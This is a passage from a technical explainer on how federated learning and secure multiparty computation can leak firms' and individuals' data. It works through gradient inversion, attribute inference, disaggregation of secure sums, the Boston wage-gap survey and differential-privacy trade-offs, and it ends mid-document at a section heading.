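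When a batch contains several records, their gradients add up and the ratio mixes their values. If a second record has a pressure of 0.2 and its *c* is −0.3, the ratio is (0.40 − 0.06) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.7, which is impossible on that scale. The attacker can tell that the division failed to recover a pressure, but not what either record contained.

Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced gradient matching, in which the attacker starts with invented records, computes their gradient and adjusts the records until their gradient matches the real one. Later versions also use knowledge of what natural photographs look like. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the method to larger batches, repeated rounds and text.

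Gradient matching still works poorly on large batches, because many different batches can produce nearly the same average gradient. According to *ARES* (2026), such attacks usually work only on batches smaller than 64 and do poorly on complex data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked image models in which contributors train only a small add-on. In batches of four, its refinement raised the similarity between recovered and original images from 0.13 to 0.63, where 1 is identical, but the gains were much smaller in batches of 16 and 32. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, narrowed the search by using the fact that a layer's gradients are mixtures of its inputs. Their attack does not require the exact batch size, since a moderate overestimate generally did no harm.

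The other approach recovers records exactly, by algebra. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block the rest. If only one record in a batch activates a unit, that unit's ratio equals the record. The SPEAR algorithm used these activation patterns to recover whole batches of up to about 25 images. Its running time grew exponentially with batch size, and *SPEAR++* (2025) extended the method to batches ten times as large. Both need a batch smaller than the number of input fields, which is common with photographs but rare with business tables.

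Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned the ratio into a chain:

1. The attacker divides the gradients at every unit, which gives a list of possible records.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and keeps those that reproduce the observed bias gradients. Mixtures fail this check. The same step reveals the record's label.
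3. It computes what the confirmed records contributed to the gradient and subtracts it.
4. Some units now have only one record left, so the attacker repeats the process until it finds no more.

A passive attacker recovered 94 to 100 per cent of image batches of up to 128 and all 64 records in a batch from a table. The attacker recovered the unusual records first, because they activate units that ordinary records do not.

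A dishonest aggregator can learn much more by choosing the model's weights. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, set the first layer so that its units slice the contributor's data along parallel lines. Subtracting neighbouring units' gradients isolates the records between two lines, and a mathematical test shows whether a slice holds only one record. The attack recovered all 2,048 of one contributor's census records in 11 rounds, with no false results. An earlier attack found nearly 1,000 after four rounds, along with about 430 false records that the attacker could not distinguish from real ones.

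These are the conditions under which each approach works:

| Attack | Records recovered at once | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Usually fewer than 64 | Knowledge of what realistic data look like |
| SPEAR | About 25 images | ReLU layer, batch smaller than number of input fields |
| *SPEAR++* | About 65 with 1,000 units | The same |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Nearly all of 128 images | Fully connected first layer, one training step |
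| Diana, Xu and colleagues | All of 2,048 table records | Dishonest aggregator, 11 rounds |

The oilfield model has the kind of first layer these attacks need, but they would probably fail on it. Each unit can reveal at most one record, and the layer has only 24 units for a batch of 128. The batch is also larger than the number of input fields, 80, and each update combines 30 steps covering about 3,840 flows. A dishonest aggregator would have to change the training procedure as well as the weights. Contributors could detect the slicing attack by inspecting the model they receive, because the attack gives every unit in the first layer the same weights.

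### Filling in a missing field

In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a record and tries to infer the rest. A supplier might know the size, date and price of a firm's orders but not which of them were urgent. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues studied this attack on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024).

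An earlier approach looked for the missing values that would best reproduce the contributor's update. It reached 71 per cent accuracy on a classification task but fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a regression task once the contributor held more than 256 records. Diana, Marfoq and their co-authors tried each possible value in a model instead and chose the one that gave the smaller prediction error. For a linear model and a yes-or-no attribute, they proved that the accuracy is at least

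$$1-\frac{4E}{\theta_s^2},$$

where *E* is the model's average squared error on the contributor's data and θₛ is how much the attribute changes the prediction. Suppose urgency adds £100 to a price and the model's typical error is £20, so that *E* is 400. The attacker can identify urgent orders with at least 1 − 1,600/10,000 = 84 per cent accuracy.

The attack therefore works best on a model that fits one contributor closely. For linear regression, an aggregator that only observes the updates can recover the model that best fits the contributor's data. For example, a joint model might have a single parameter, the price per mile of a delivery. In one round it starts at £2.00 and the firm's training raises it by 50p. In another it starts at £3.00 and the firm's training raises it by 30p. The increase shrinks by 20p for every £1 added to the starting price, so it would reach zero at £4.50, the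 firm's own price per mile.

With *d* parameters, *d* + 1 exchanges are enough if the firm trains on all its records at every step. With smaller batches, the result is approximate and improves with more exchanges. Of the attacks on updates described here, this one comes closest to exposing how a business works, because a regression on a firm's own prices or costs may be close to its pricing formula.

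This calculation is not possible for neural networks, so the researchers used the last model that the contributor returned. In a test with ten contributors and American census data, this method identified people's sex with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for the earlier approach. Accuracy rose to 94 per cent when the aggregator interfered for 50 rounds by sending back adjusted versions of the contributor's own model instead of the group's. On medical bills, the method identified smokers with 96 per cent accuracy even without interference, but that is less impressive than it looks because always guessing "non-smoker" would also be right far more than half the time.

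Extra local training protects against only some of these attacks. When contributors made five passes through their data before reporting, the earlier attack did no better than guessing, while the new passive attack was almost unaffected. The extra training obscures the gradient but also brings the returned model closer to the contributor's own. Contributors with small data sets were more exposed, because a model fits a small data set more closely.

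### How realistic are these attacks?

According to *SPEAR++*, the vulnerability of real systems "remains in dispute" because most reconstruction attacks lack guarantees. In November 2025, Domingo-Ferrer raised doubts about most privacy attacks on machine learning, including membership inference. He was writing about risks to people, and his arguments apply unevenly to firms.

A person matched to a record can say it belongs to somebody else with the same characteristics, but a firm in a joint project rarely has this defence because the group is small, the aggregator knows who sent each update, and a site's logs usually cover everything that happened there. Domingo-Ferrer also argues that sensitive details stay hidden when similar records have different values. That protects a firm whose orders resemble everybody else's, but a firm with an unusual product or customer may have no similar records.

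His strongest point about reconstruction is that an attacker without the original data cannot objectively tell whether a recovered record is real. A plausible image may be invented, and a table of numbers is even harder to judge. This was a fair criticism of gradient matching, but the two exact attacks of 2026 include an objective test. A competitor could also check a recovered invoice against known part numbers or list prices.

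Domingo-Ferrer expects attackers who guess at records to find mostly common ones, although rare ones are more sensitive. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found the opposite with exact attacks, which recovered unusual records first. Krüger and colleagues had found something similar with rare molecules.

His doubts are more convincing given the conditions these attacks require. Exact recovery by an honest-but-curious aggregator has worked best when contributors send the gradient of a single training step, but most practical systems take many steps between updates to save bandwidth. Contributors who take many steps and check the models they receive have little reason to fear that an aggregator will recover individual records from their updates.

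Property inference works under those conditions. The oilfield sites took 30 steps, and a simple attack still ranked their traffic well. The uneven division of the data made this easier. Real sites with similar traffic would be harder to tell apart, though they would also have less to hide. A firm's mix of products, faults or customers is easiest to infer when it differs sharply from its rivals', and such a firm also has the most to lose.

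Domingo-Ferrer also warns that differential privacy can cut a model's accuracy by a tenth or more, and the oilfield experiment supports this. When Aljumaily and colleagues used clipping and noise to block sabotage, the strongest setting lowered the detector's score from 0.708 to 0.615, and ε was still about 17, too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Splitting the updates between two servers left the score at 0.708.

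## The Boston wage survey: adding up figures without seeing them

The oilfield sites hid their updates by splitting each one between two servers. Employers in Boston have used a similar method since 2015 to measure how much less women earn than men across the area, without showing anyone what they pay. The method is a form of secure multiparty computation, which uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing their individual data.

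The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, runs the survey. Many businesses had promised to take part, but the project stalled. According to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) in *PETs in Practice*, the businesses feared legal and commercial trouble if they handed over payroll data, and outside organisations that might have held the data feared lawsuits. Boston University proposed a system that needed no trusted holder, then spent two years building it and explaining it to employers.

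### What employers entered and who held it

Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the original system. Each employer opened a web page that looked like a spreadsheet and entered its total pay for each gender and job category. For every figure, the employer's browser drew a random number, called a mask, and the calculation ran as follows:

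1. The browser added the mask to the true figure and sent the result to a server at the university.
2. It encrypted the mask so that only the council could read it, and stored it on the same server.
3. The server added up all the masked figures.
4. The council downloaded that total and the encrypted masks, decrypted and added the masks, and subtracted their sum from the total.

Suppose three employers have payrolls of $40 million, $25 million and $35 million, and draw masks of 512, 847 and 130. The server receives 552, 872 and 165, which add up to 1,589. The council adds up the masks and gets 1,489, and the difference between the two totals is the joint payroll, $100 million. The university has the masked figures but not the masks, and the council has the masks but not the individual masked figures, so neither can work out any single employer's payroll. Real masks are far larger. The arithmetic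 wraps round at 2⁶⁴, as a clock wraps round at 12, so a masked figure is equally likely to be any number in the range.

The two institutions could recover every payroll by combining what they hold. Lapets and his co-authors argue that neither would, because both depend on their reputations and would be legally liable. Some employers still required both to sign non-disclosure agreements. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable penalties would be more useful.

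The council is now housed at the university, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes the masks as going to an independent third party. If that party is still the council, one institution houses both the masks and the masked figures.

The original system also encrypted the masks with a 1,024-bit key, although US federal standards already required 2,048 bits. The server stored both the masked figures and the encrypted masks, so anyone who copied them and later broke the key could unmask every employer's figures from that round.

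### What the council published

The Boston Women's Workforce Council works only with the combined data, according to its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. Its reports give average pay by gender, race and job category. By 2023 employers were also reporting their industry and their employees' length of service and bonuses, according to the council's *2023 Annual Report*. For every dollar men earned, women earned 21 cents less in 2023 and 12 cents less in 2025.

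About 40 employers took part in the first collection, in 2015. The later figures come from the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, its 2023 report and the university:

| Report | Employers | Employees | Employees per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | 1,632 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 | 1,456 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 | 1,138 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | 1,164 |
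| 2023 | 103 | 165,475 | 1,607 |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 | 1,238 |

These totals reveal something about who took part. Between 2023 and 2025 the survey lost a net two employers but about 40,000 employees, so at least one very large employer probably left. A competitor that knew which one could roughly estimate its local workforce. Men's average bonuses in the survey fell by 40 per cent over the same period, which may be partly because the employers that left paid larger bonuses.

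The council publishes figures for an industry only if at least eight companies report in it. Like the minimum-count rules that statistical offices use, this rule does not take company size into account. In 2023 exactly eight healthcare companies took part, and they supplied about 82,700 employee records, half of the total. The council reported that 69 per cent of these workers were women.

Suppose one hospital group employed 40,000 of these workers, 65 per cent of them women. It could subtract its own 26,000 women from the total of about 57,100 and find that women made up 73 per cent of the workforce at the other seven companies. If one of those seven employed most of the remaining workers, the share of women there would be close to 73 per cent.

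Himmelsbach et al. report that each employer also receives its rank among the participants but not their names. An employer can learn much less about any one rival from its rank among a hundred employers than a seller could from the Agri Stats ranks, some of which compared eight sellers.

### SCRAM: a much smaller group

MIT's SCRAM project (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) applied the same principle to data that companies are even less willing to share. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot with six large companies. One calculation counted how many of the companies had adopted each of 171 security measures. The other linked the money lost in 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed.

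SCRAM computed on encrypted data, and decrypting a result required every company's key, so each company could veto the release of any total. A Boston employer has to trust the council and the university to stick to the agreed totals.

A veto helps only if companies can recognise a revealing total, and with six contributors many totals are revealing. If all six have adopted a measure, the count reveals everyone's answer. If five have, the sixth learns that all its partners have. If a loss total comes from a single incident, it equals the affected company's exact loss, and a partner that has read about the breach in the news may know which company that was. Requiring each loss total to include losses from several companies would prevent this, but fewer totals would be released.

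### Masks that cancel

Federated learning uses a version of the method called secure aggregation. Each pair of contributors agrees on a random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. These masks cancel when the aggregator adds up the contributions, so nobody has to collect the masks.

Suppose Firms A, B and C hold 40, 25 and 35. A and B agree on 12, A and C on 7, and B and C on 30. They send:

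- Firm A: 40 + 12 + 7 = 59
- Firm B: 25 − 12 + 30 = 43
- Firm C: 35 − 7 − 30 = −2

The aggregator adds 59, 43 and −2 and gets 100. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel and the total is correct, even though none of the three messages shows a firm's true figure. In joint training, the firms do this for every parameter in the model, generating the masks from short secret numbers that each pair shares.

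If Firm C loses its connection before sending, the masks no longer cancel. The aggregator has 59 + 43 = 102, which is A's and B's true total of 65 plus the 37 in masks they added for C. A protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2016 handles dropouts by having each firm give the others pieces of its secrets in advance. The aggregator can learn nothing from a few pieces, but with enough of them it can rebuild the missing firm's masks and subtract the 37.

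With this repair, if C was only slow and its −2 arrives late, the aggregator can add back the 37 and recover C's figure, 35. To prevent this, each firm also adds a private mask, say 500 for C, and distributes pieces of that too. The other firms release the pieces of a firm's shared masks if it drops out, or the pieces of its private mask if it stays. They never release both, so if C's message of 498 arrives late, the aggregator can recover only 498 + 37 = 535.

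The guarantee fails if enough parties collude. With enough pieces from cooperating firms, the aggregator can rebuild all of another firm's masks. Firms B and C can also subtract their combined 60 from the total to find the remaining firm's figure, as nine colluding MELLODDY companies could have done.

### What successive sums give away

Secure aggregation hides everything except the sum, but the sum may be enough to reveal a firm's figure. If only two firms contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the sum to get the other's, as the motor-home dealers in Tucker County could. Lapets and colleagues required at least five employers before the council could calculate a result, but they did not measure how much the results revealed about individual employers.

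Changing the group from round to round is a less obvious danger, because totals that each cover several firms can together reveal every firm's figure. Suppose Firms A, B and C take part two at a time, and their figures stay the same. The totals are 65 for A and B, 60 for B and C, and 75 for A and C. These add up to 200 and count each firm twice, so the three firms' figures add up to 100. Subtracting the 60 for B and C leaves 40 for A, and the same method gives 25 for B and 35 for C.

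Model updates do change between rounds. If B's figure had risen by 2 before it joined C, the totals would be 65, 62 and 75, and the same calculation would give 39, 26 and 36. Each answer is wrong by one, and more rounds would average out such errors. In general, if *A* is a table with a 1 wherever a contributor took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere, and **b** is the list of totals, the attacker looks for the contributions **x** that best fit them all:

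$$\tilde{\mathbf x} = \arg\min_{\mathbf x}\ \lVert \mathbf b - A\,\mathbf x\rVert^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression. It needs at least as many rounds as there are contributors, and the groups have to differ.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can infer the attendance table from summaries that operators of federated learning systems routinely collect to find faults, such as how many rounds each device joined over a period. The attack searches for the attendance pattern that fits both these counts and the published sums, then uses regression to estimate each participant's average update. It worked with up to thousands of participants. Attacks that need an individual update could then use these estimates.

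### Inferring one contributor's properties

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, estimated a single number for each contributor instead of reconstructing whole updates. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, and the errors in estimating each of them add up.

The attacker needs some data like the contributors' own. In each round it trains a simple detector on mock updates, some from data that include a target record and some from data that do not. The detector multiplies each value in an update by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *g*, which tends to differ between the two kinds of update. Because the score is itself a weighted sum, the score of the combined update equals the sum of the contributors' scores:

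$$g\Big(\sum_i \Delta W_i\Big)=\sum_i g(\Delta W_i) .$$

The attacker can therefore score the published total from each of many rounds and use regression to estimate each contributor's score. It then finds the set of contributors most likely to hold the record, giving more weight to rounds where the detector worked well.

The experiments used 50 contributors, called clients, and a random ten took part in each of 300 rounds. The data were small images of digits, clothes and objects. Five of the clients had the property the attacker was looking for, and the attacker knew which clients took part in each round.

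Kerkouche and his co-authors measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of accused clients that have the property and the share of all clients with the property that the attack finds. An attack that finds four of the five clients with the property and wrongly accuses one other scores 0.8. Accusing all 50 clients scores about 0.18.

The attack's best scores when looking for a particular record were 0.86 in one setting and 0.79 in another. The older method, based on *Gradient Disaggregation*, reached 0.83 in the second setting at round 20 but then quickly got worse. Steadier results are more useful because an attacker who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell when to stop. Across the tests with 50 clients, the new method's lowest score was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the old one.

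The attack can also help the group. Kerkouche and his co-authors used it to find clients that sabotaged the training with updates that made the model worse. They needed only the sums, whereas the oilfield protocol needed two servers and a special check to catch saboteurs. In one such test, the older method scored a perfect 1.0 and the new one scored 0.76. But the older method's score fell to 0.69 with 100 clients and 0.21 with 200, while the new one's fell less.

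Finding one record became harder as clients held more data. Clients in some tests held only 25 or 50 images each, so a firm with thousands of records should be better protected from membership inference. Sabotage was easier to detect regardless of the amount of data, because it changes the whole update. An unusual product mix also affects the whole update, as a site's mix of attacks did in the oilfield experiment, so a firm-level secret may be recoverable from the sums even when a single record is not. Kerkouche and his co-authors did not test for such secrets.

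In these attacks the aggregator is honest but curious, so contributors cannot detect them. A dishonest aggregator can weaken the protection further, for example by tampering with the shared model so that one contributor's update dominates the sum. Contributors can use cryptographic checks to catch or prevent much of this, though the checks take extra computing time.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

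Massachusetts extended the Boston approach to the whole state in 2025, under a law that requires employers with 100 or more workers to file copies of their federal workforce forms. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025) covers 3,014 forms from private and nonprofit employers with more than 816,000 employees in total. The forms recorded race, gender and job category but not pay, because the federal regulator had not required pay data.

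Here the analysts did see employers' figures. They received the forms as typed or handwritten documents, extracted the numbers with text-recognition software and corrected large discrepancies by hand. They kept the files on computers that had never been connected to the internet and used secure computation only for the analysis. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) identifies the secure-computation software as ORQ, a system from one of the university's laboratories.

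The team installed the privacy software on its own computers, so it appears to have controlled every party in the computation. This may limit what an intruder on one machine could learn, but employers still had to trust the team, as they would a statistical office. The team also added a little noise to the published results, which makes it harder to isolate an employer by subtraction. The 2026 report covered 1,526 private and nonprofit forms and about 760,000 employees, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Releases 2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026).

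Much larger systems count events on people's devices. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes Divvi Up, a service that has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, including measurements from the Firefox browser. Each device splits its measurement between two separately run servers, as the oilfield sites did with their updates. The servers check that each report is in the right form without seeing its value.

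Jones and Geoghegan say that the hardest part of such a project was finding an independent organisation to run the other server. Their nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, now sells that service. A consortium of firms could buy it too, but a total over ten firms would hide each firm far less well than a total over millions of browsers hides each browser.

### Limiting what the sums reveal

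The simplest defence against regression is to keep the group fixed. If the same ten firms take part in every round, every equation contains the same ten unknowns, and no number of rounds can separate them. But if a different firm misses each round, ten rounds provide enough equations to estimate every firm's average update. MELLODDY required all ten companies to stay connected for this kind of reason. The drawback of this requirement is that a single lost connection can hold up all the other firms.

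A minimum group size protects against direct subtraction, but it also has to apply to the difference between two groups. The haulage association's totals for nine and ten firms would both pass a minimum of five, but subtracting one from the other still reveals the newcomer's figure. Boston's minimum alone would not stop the council from calculating one result before a late employer submitted its data and another afterwards. The agreed procedure protects employers from this by having the council calculate the result at the end of the session.

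Limits on repeated queries deal with this more directly. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the council must settle its questions before each session, which usually lasts two weeks, because the university writes the code for them in advance. An analyst therefore cannot look at one table and then request another that leaves out a single employer. The council sees this as a drawback because it cannot add questions later.

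*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cuts the number of exchanges to one. It cites an experiment in which an attacker who combined one contributor's updates from many rounds identified 25.3 per cent of its training records, with false alarms for 0.1 per cent of other records. An attacker with a single snapshot identified 0.18 per cent. Both attacks used individual updates, but an attacker who sees only totals can get closer to individual updates by running a regression on totals from changing groups.

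In *HE-OFT*, each firm adapts a public model to its own data and sends in one encrypted contribution. The aggregator combines the contributions without decrypting them. Nobody receives the finished model, because all firms but one could then work together to subtract their own parts and recover the last firm's. Firms can only query the model, up to a set number of times, and it returns only the most likely category. If it returned a score for every category, a firm could recover the model's final layer with one more query than the layer has inputs, or 769 queries for a layer with 768 inputs.

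The system was right 61 to 79 per cent of the time on five tasks, compared with 20 to 48 per cent for a firm training alone. It kept 85 to 96 per cent of the accuracy of a joint model that everyone could see. Answering one question took 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or one to four minutes with a graphics processor. That may suit a bank that wants a second opinion on a suspicious payment, but not one that has to check every payment as it happens.

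*HE-OFT* also depends on an honest aggregator, because when the aggregator asks the firms to decrypt an item, they cannot tell whether it is an answer or part of the model. Verified server code addresses this kind of risk. The employers in Boston faced a similar risk because their browsers downloaded the masking program from the university's server each time, and a dishonest program could have sent the payroll figures unmasked.

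One remedy is a browser extension of fewer than 100 lines that runs such a program only if several auditors have approved it. The US National Science Foundation's research repository lists it alongside *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, a later paper by the Boston team. Publishing the code, as Divvi Up does, lets outsiders look for faults but does not by itself prove which version a server is running. Verifying the code would not have stopped the attack by Kerkouche and colleagues, because their aggregator ran the right program and then used regression on the totals.

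## Traffic data with noise added: protection when only a few firms take part

Secure aggregation hides each firm's figure but leaves the sum exact, so a reader with enough sums can still work out individual firms' figures. Adding random noise makes the sums inexact, which hinders this but also makes them less useful. Wang, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces*, modelled this trade-off for a city that wants traffic data and the ride-hailing and mapping companies that could supply it.

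### Estimating traffic from a few firms' cars

Many main roads have no sensors, so the city runs the traffic lights on a fixed timetable without knowing how much traffic arrives. The companies know when and where their own vehicles stopped at each red light. The queue grows backwards from the stop line, and its speed of growth shows how fast traffic is arriving. If the queue lengthens by 2 metres a second and a stationary car takes up 7 metres, a car joins it every 3.5 seconds.

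For each vehicle that stopped, a firm records the time since the light turned red, *t*, and the distance from the stop line, *h*. The speed of the queue is the slope of the line that best fits these points:

$$\psi = \frac{\sum t\,h}{\sum t^2}.$$

For two vehicles that stopped after 10 and 30 seconds, at 20 and 60 metres, the estimated slope is (200 + 1,800) / (100 + 900) = 2 metres a second. A firm can estimate the slope from a sample of the traffic. The city combines the firms' estimates and uses them to set the length and timing of the green lights.

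The firms in the model have a secret of each kind to protect. Whether a particular vehicle appears in the data is a record-level secret. The size of the fleet, or its spread across the city, is a firm-level secret that could reveal a company's market share. Each firm protects its data as follows:

1. It calculates four sums over its stops: their number, Σ*t*², Σ*th* and Σ*h*².
2. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to each sum, scaled to the most that one stop could change them.
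3. It invents a set of stops that fits the noisy sums.
4. It sends the invented stops to the city.

The noise matters less for a firm with more data, because the sums grow with the data while the noise stays the same size. Suppose a firm has 10,000 stops, spread evenly over a 60-second red light, and divides the noise equally among the four sums. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, the noise typically shifts the slope by about 0.8 per cent.

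### How much accuracy the city should demand

Wang and colleagues treat the exchange as a game in which the city first tells each firm how accurate the data must be, and each firm then decides whether to share and how much noise to add within that limit. The city wants shorter delays for everyone. A firm wants them too, because its own vehicles use the road, but it also bears a privacy cost, which the simulations set at 90 times ε.

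A simple example shows why a demanding city can end up with nothing. Suppose a firm values the improvement that its data bring at 80√ε, so that its net gain from sharing is

$$80\sqrt{\varepsilon}-90\,\varepsilon .$$

If the city requires an ε of at least 0.9, the firm's net gain is 75.9 − 81 = −5.1, and it refuses to share its data. If the city requires at least 0.5, the firm's net gain is 56.6 − 45 = 11.6, and it shares. With no requirement, the firm would choose an ε of about 0.2, where its net gain is largest, and send much noisier data. The firm's net gain falls to zero at 0.79, so the city does best by requiring an ε just below that.

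Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result: if the other firms' choices stay the same, requiring less accuracy never weakens a firm's incentive to share. They then simulated three junctions on a main road in Hangzhou, China, at peak traffic, with two firms that each had a fifth of the vehicles. When the city demanded high accuracy, one or both firms refused to share. When it demanded moderate accuracy, both shared, and the noisy data still improved the timing of the lights.

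Firms in the model also have a reason to leave the sharing to others, because a firm benefits from its rival's data whether or not it contributes, and its own data add less once the rival has shared. In an invented example with three firms, some of which lose out when they share alongside a rival, the firms' choices never settle. If only Firm 3 shares, Firm 1 gains by joining, and Firm 3 then does better to withdraw. Firm 2 then joins, Firm 1 withdraws, Firm 3 returns and Firm 2 withdraws, so Firm 3 is again sharing alone.

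The privacy cost is the weakest part of the model because the figure of 90 is an assumption rather than a measure of firms' concerns. A more robust conclusion is that a choice of noise levels can bring in firms that would refuse to share raw data. Wang and colleagues mention two such refusals, one by private bus operators in Hong Kong and one by European carmakers over electric vehicle test data.

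### A vehicle is easier to hide than a fleet

Noise large enough to hide a single stop does little to hide the total for a firm that makes thousands of them. In the example above, the noise on the number of stops has a standard deviation of about 19, so the city can estimate the firm's 10,000 stops to within about 38, or 0.4 per cent, 19 times out of 20. If the figure is 11,000 the next month, the city can tell that the firm's traffic grew by about a tenth. It could also estimate the size of the firm's fleet, much as a rival can from trip counts.

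Wang and colleagues prove the rule behind the earlier haulage example, that the bound for *b* records that change together is *b* times ε, and show that the allowance for failure, δ, grows even faster. By their formula, an allowance of 1/100,000 for one stop rises to about a third for 20 stops and passes 1 at 23 stops, from which point the guarantee excludes nothing. The method hides differences of only a few vehicles in fleet size, although they present it as protecting both secrets. The per-record method that the Census Bureau considered also protects large employers less, but the loss for each size of firm is stated in advance.

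Individual vehicles also get less protection than they seem to. The calculation covers a single stop, but a commuter's car that stops at all three junctions on 20 working days contributes 60 stops, so the bound for that car is 30. Near and Darais similarly warn in the NIST guidelines that noise hiding one taxi trip does not hide a passenger's usual destinations, and that noise hiding one electricity meter reading does not hide a customer who runs Bitcoin-mining equipment.

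### Noise for a whole firm

To hide a whole firm, the noise has to cover the largest figure that any firm could report. Suppose that figure is 100. For a single total, publishers often use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times100}{\varepsilon},$$

or about 141 at ε = 1. The noise is the same size however many firms take part, so its relative effect depends on how large the total is:

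| Firms | Largest possible total | Noise as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.014% |

These percentages are minimums, because most firms report less than the maximum. If ten firms average 40 each, the noise is 35 per cent of their total of 400. Gary Howarth, who helped write the final guidelines, made the general point when NIST released them in March 2025 that small groups tend to stand out more, so they may need more noise.

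The figures in the table also depend on the firms trusting the aggregator to add the noise. If each of ten firms adds the full amount to its own figure instead, the errors combine to 141 × √10, or about 447, which is 45 per cent of the largest possible total. Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra error, because the aggregator sees only the sum and each firm can therefore add just a small part of the noise. But firms that collude can subtract their own parts, so the others have to add more noise to compensate.

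Joint training is harder still, because each update contains thousands or millions of numbers and training takes many rounds. Systems with millions of phones can add less noise by picking a random few for each round, so that an observer does not know who took part. A small consortium usually cannot do this, because every firm takes part in every round. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) reports that when five industrial sites were building a product-defect detector, training failed to converge with noise meant to hide each contributor's whole data.

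### Noise inside each organisation

Researchers have often responded to this problem by protecting records instead of firms. In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argued that this is the better choice when a few organisations train a model together. They had in mind hospitals, banks and schools, where the law protects the people in the records and may require the organisations to disclose that they take part. They added that organisations in different places may face different rules, so each should set its own ε. The argument is sound for patients and pupils, but protecting records does not help a taxi company hide its fleet or a drug company hide its research programme.

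In this scheme, each organisation limits how much any one record can affect a training step and adds noise at every step. The update is already noisy when the organisation sends it, so the privacy guarantee for each record holds against both the aggregator and the other members. Joining the group does not weaken this guarantee, because the organisation would add the same noise if it trained alone.

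Joining also reduces the damage from the noise. Each organisation's noise is independent, so averaging ten updates cancels much of it. Liu and colleagues showed the effect in a simplified case in which each of *K* organisations estimates one number, its own true average. If τ² is the variance of the true averages and *v* is the error variance of each organisation's own estimate, the expected squared errors are

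$$E_{\text{alone}} = v, \qquad E_{\text{joint}} = \frac{v}{K}+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\tau^2 .$$

The last term is the error added by using a group average when organisations differ. Suppose ten organisations have true averages with a variance of 1. Limited data give each estimate an error variance of 0.5, and privacy noise adds 3.5.

| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.50 | 4.00 |
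| All use the joint average | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Best mixture of the two | 0.35 | 1.12 |

An organisation does better alone than with the joint average when no noise is added, but much worse when it is. The noise adds 3.5 to the error of an organisation working alone and only 0.35 to the error of the joint average. The mixture keeps a separate model for each organisation but penalises differences from the group's average. The best strength for that penalty is *v*/τ², which here rises from 0.5 to 4 when the organisations add noise.

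Liu and colleagues tested the mixture on four data sets, including exam scores from different schools and readings from roadside vehicle sensors. It matched or beat several more complicated methods, except under very strong privacy protection, where plain averaging could do better. But the advantage depends on choosing the right penalty, and testing each candidate value on private data weakens the privacy protection. In their simplified case, trying about ten values could cancel the gain.

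In 2026, Kuehne-Schlinkert trained a classifier on 10,000 records from Texas100, a public benchmark of hospital records with 100 categories, and ran a membership inference attack on it. The attack score is the chance that the attack ranks a training record above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Noise per record | Accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.79 |
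| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

The weaker noise removed most of the attack's advantage and lowered accuracy by 11 points. The stronger noise lowered accuracy by another 21 points and added almost no further protection. These results come from training in one place, on a data set that leaks more than most. Noise reduces accuracy less on larger data sets, because it has to hide only one record. In Liu and colleagues' simplified case, doubling the number of records cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. A large firm can therefore hide its individual records with little loss of accuracy, but the smaller noise also makes its overall patterns easier to see.

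### Linking noisy updates after shuffling

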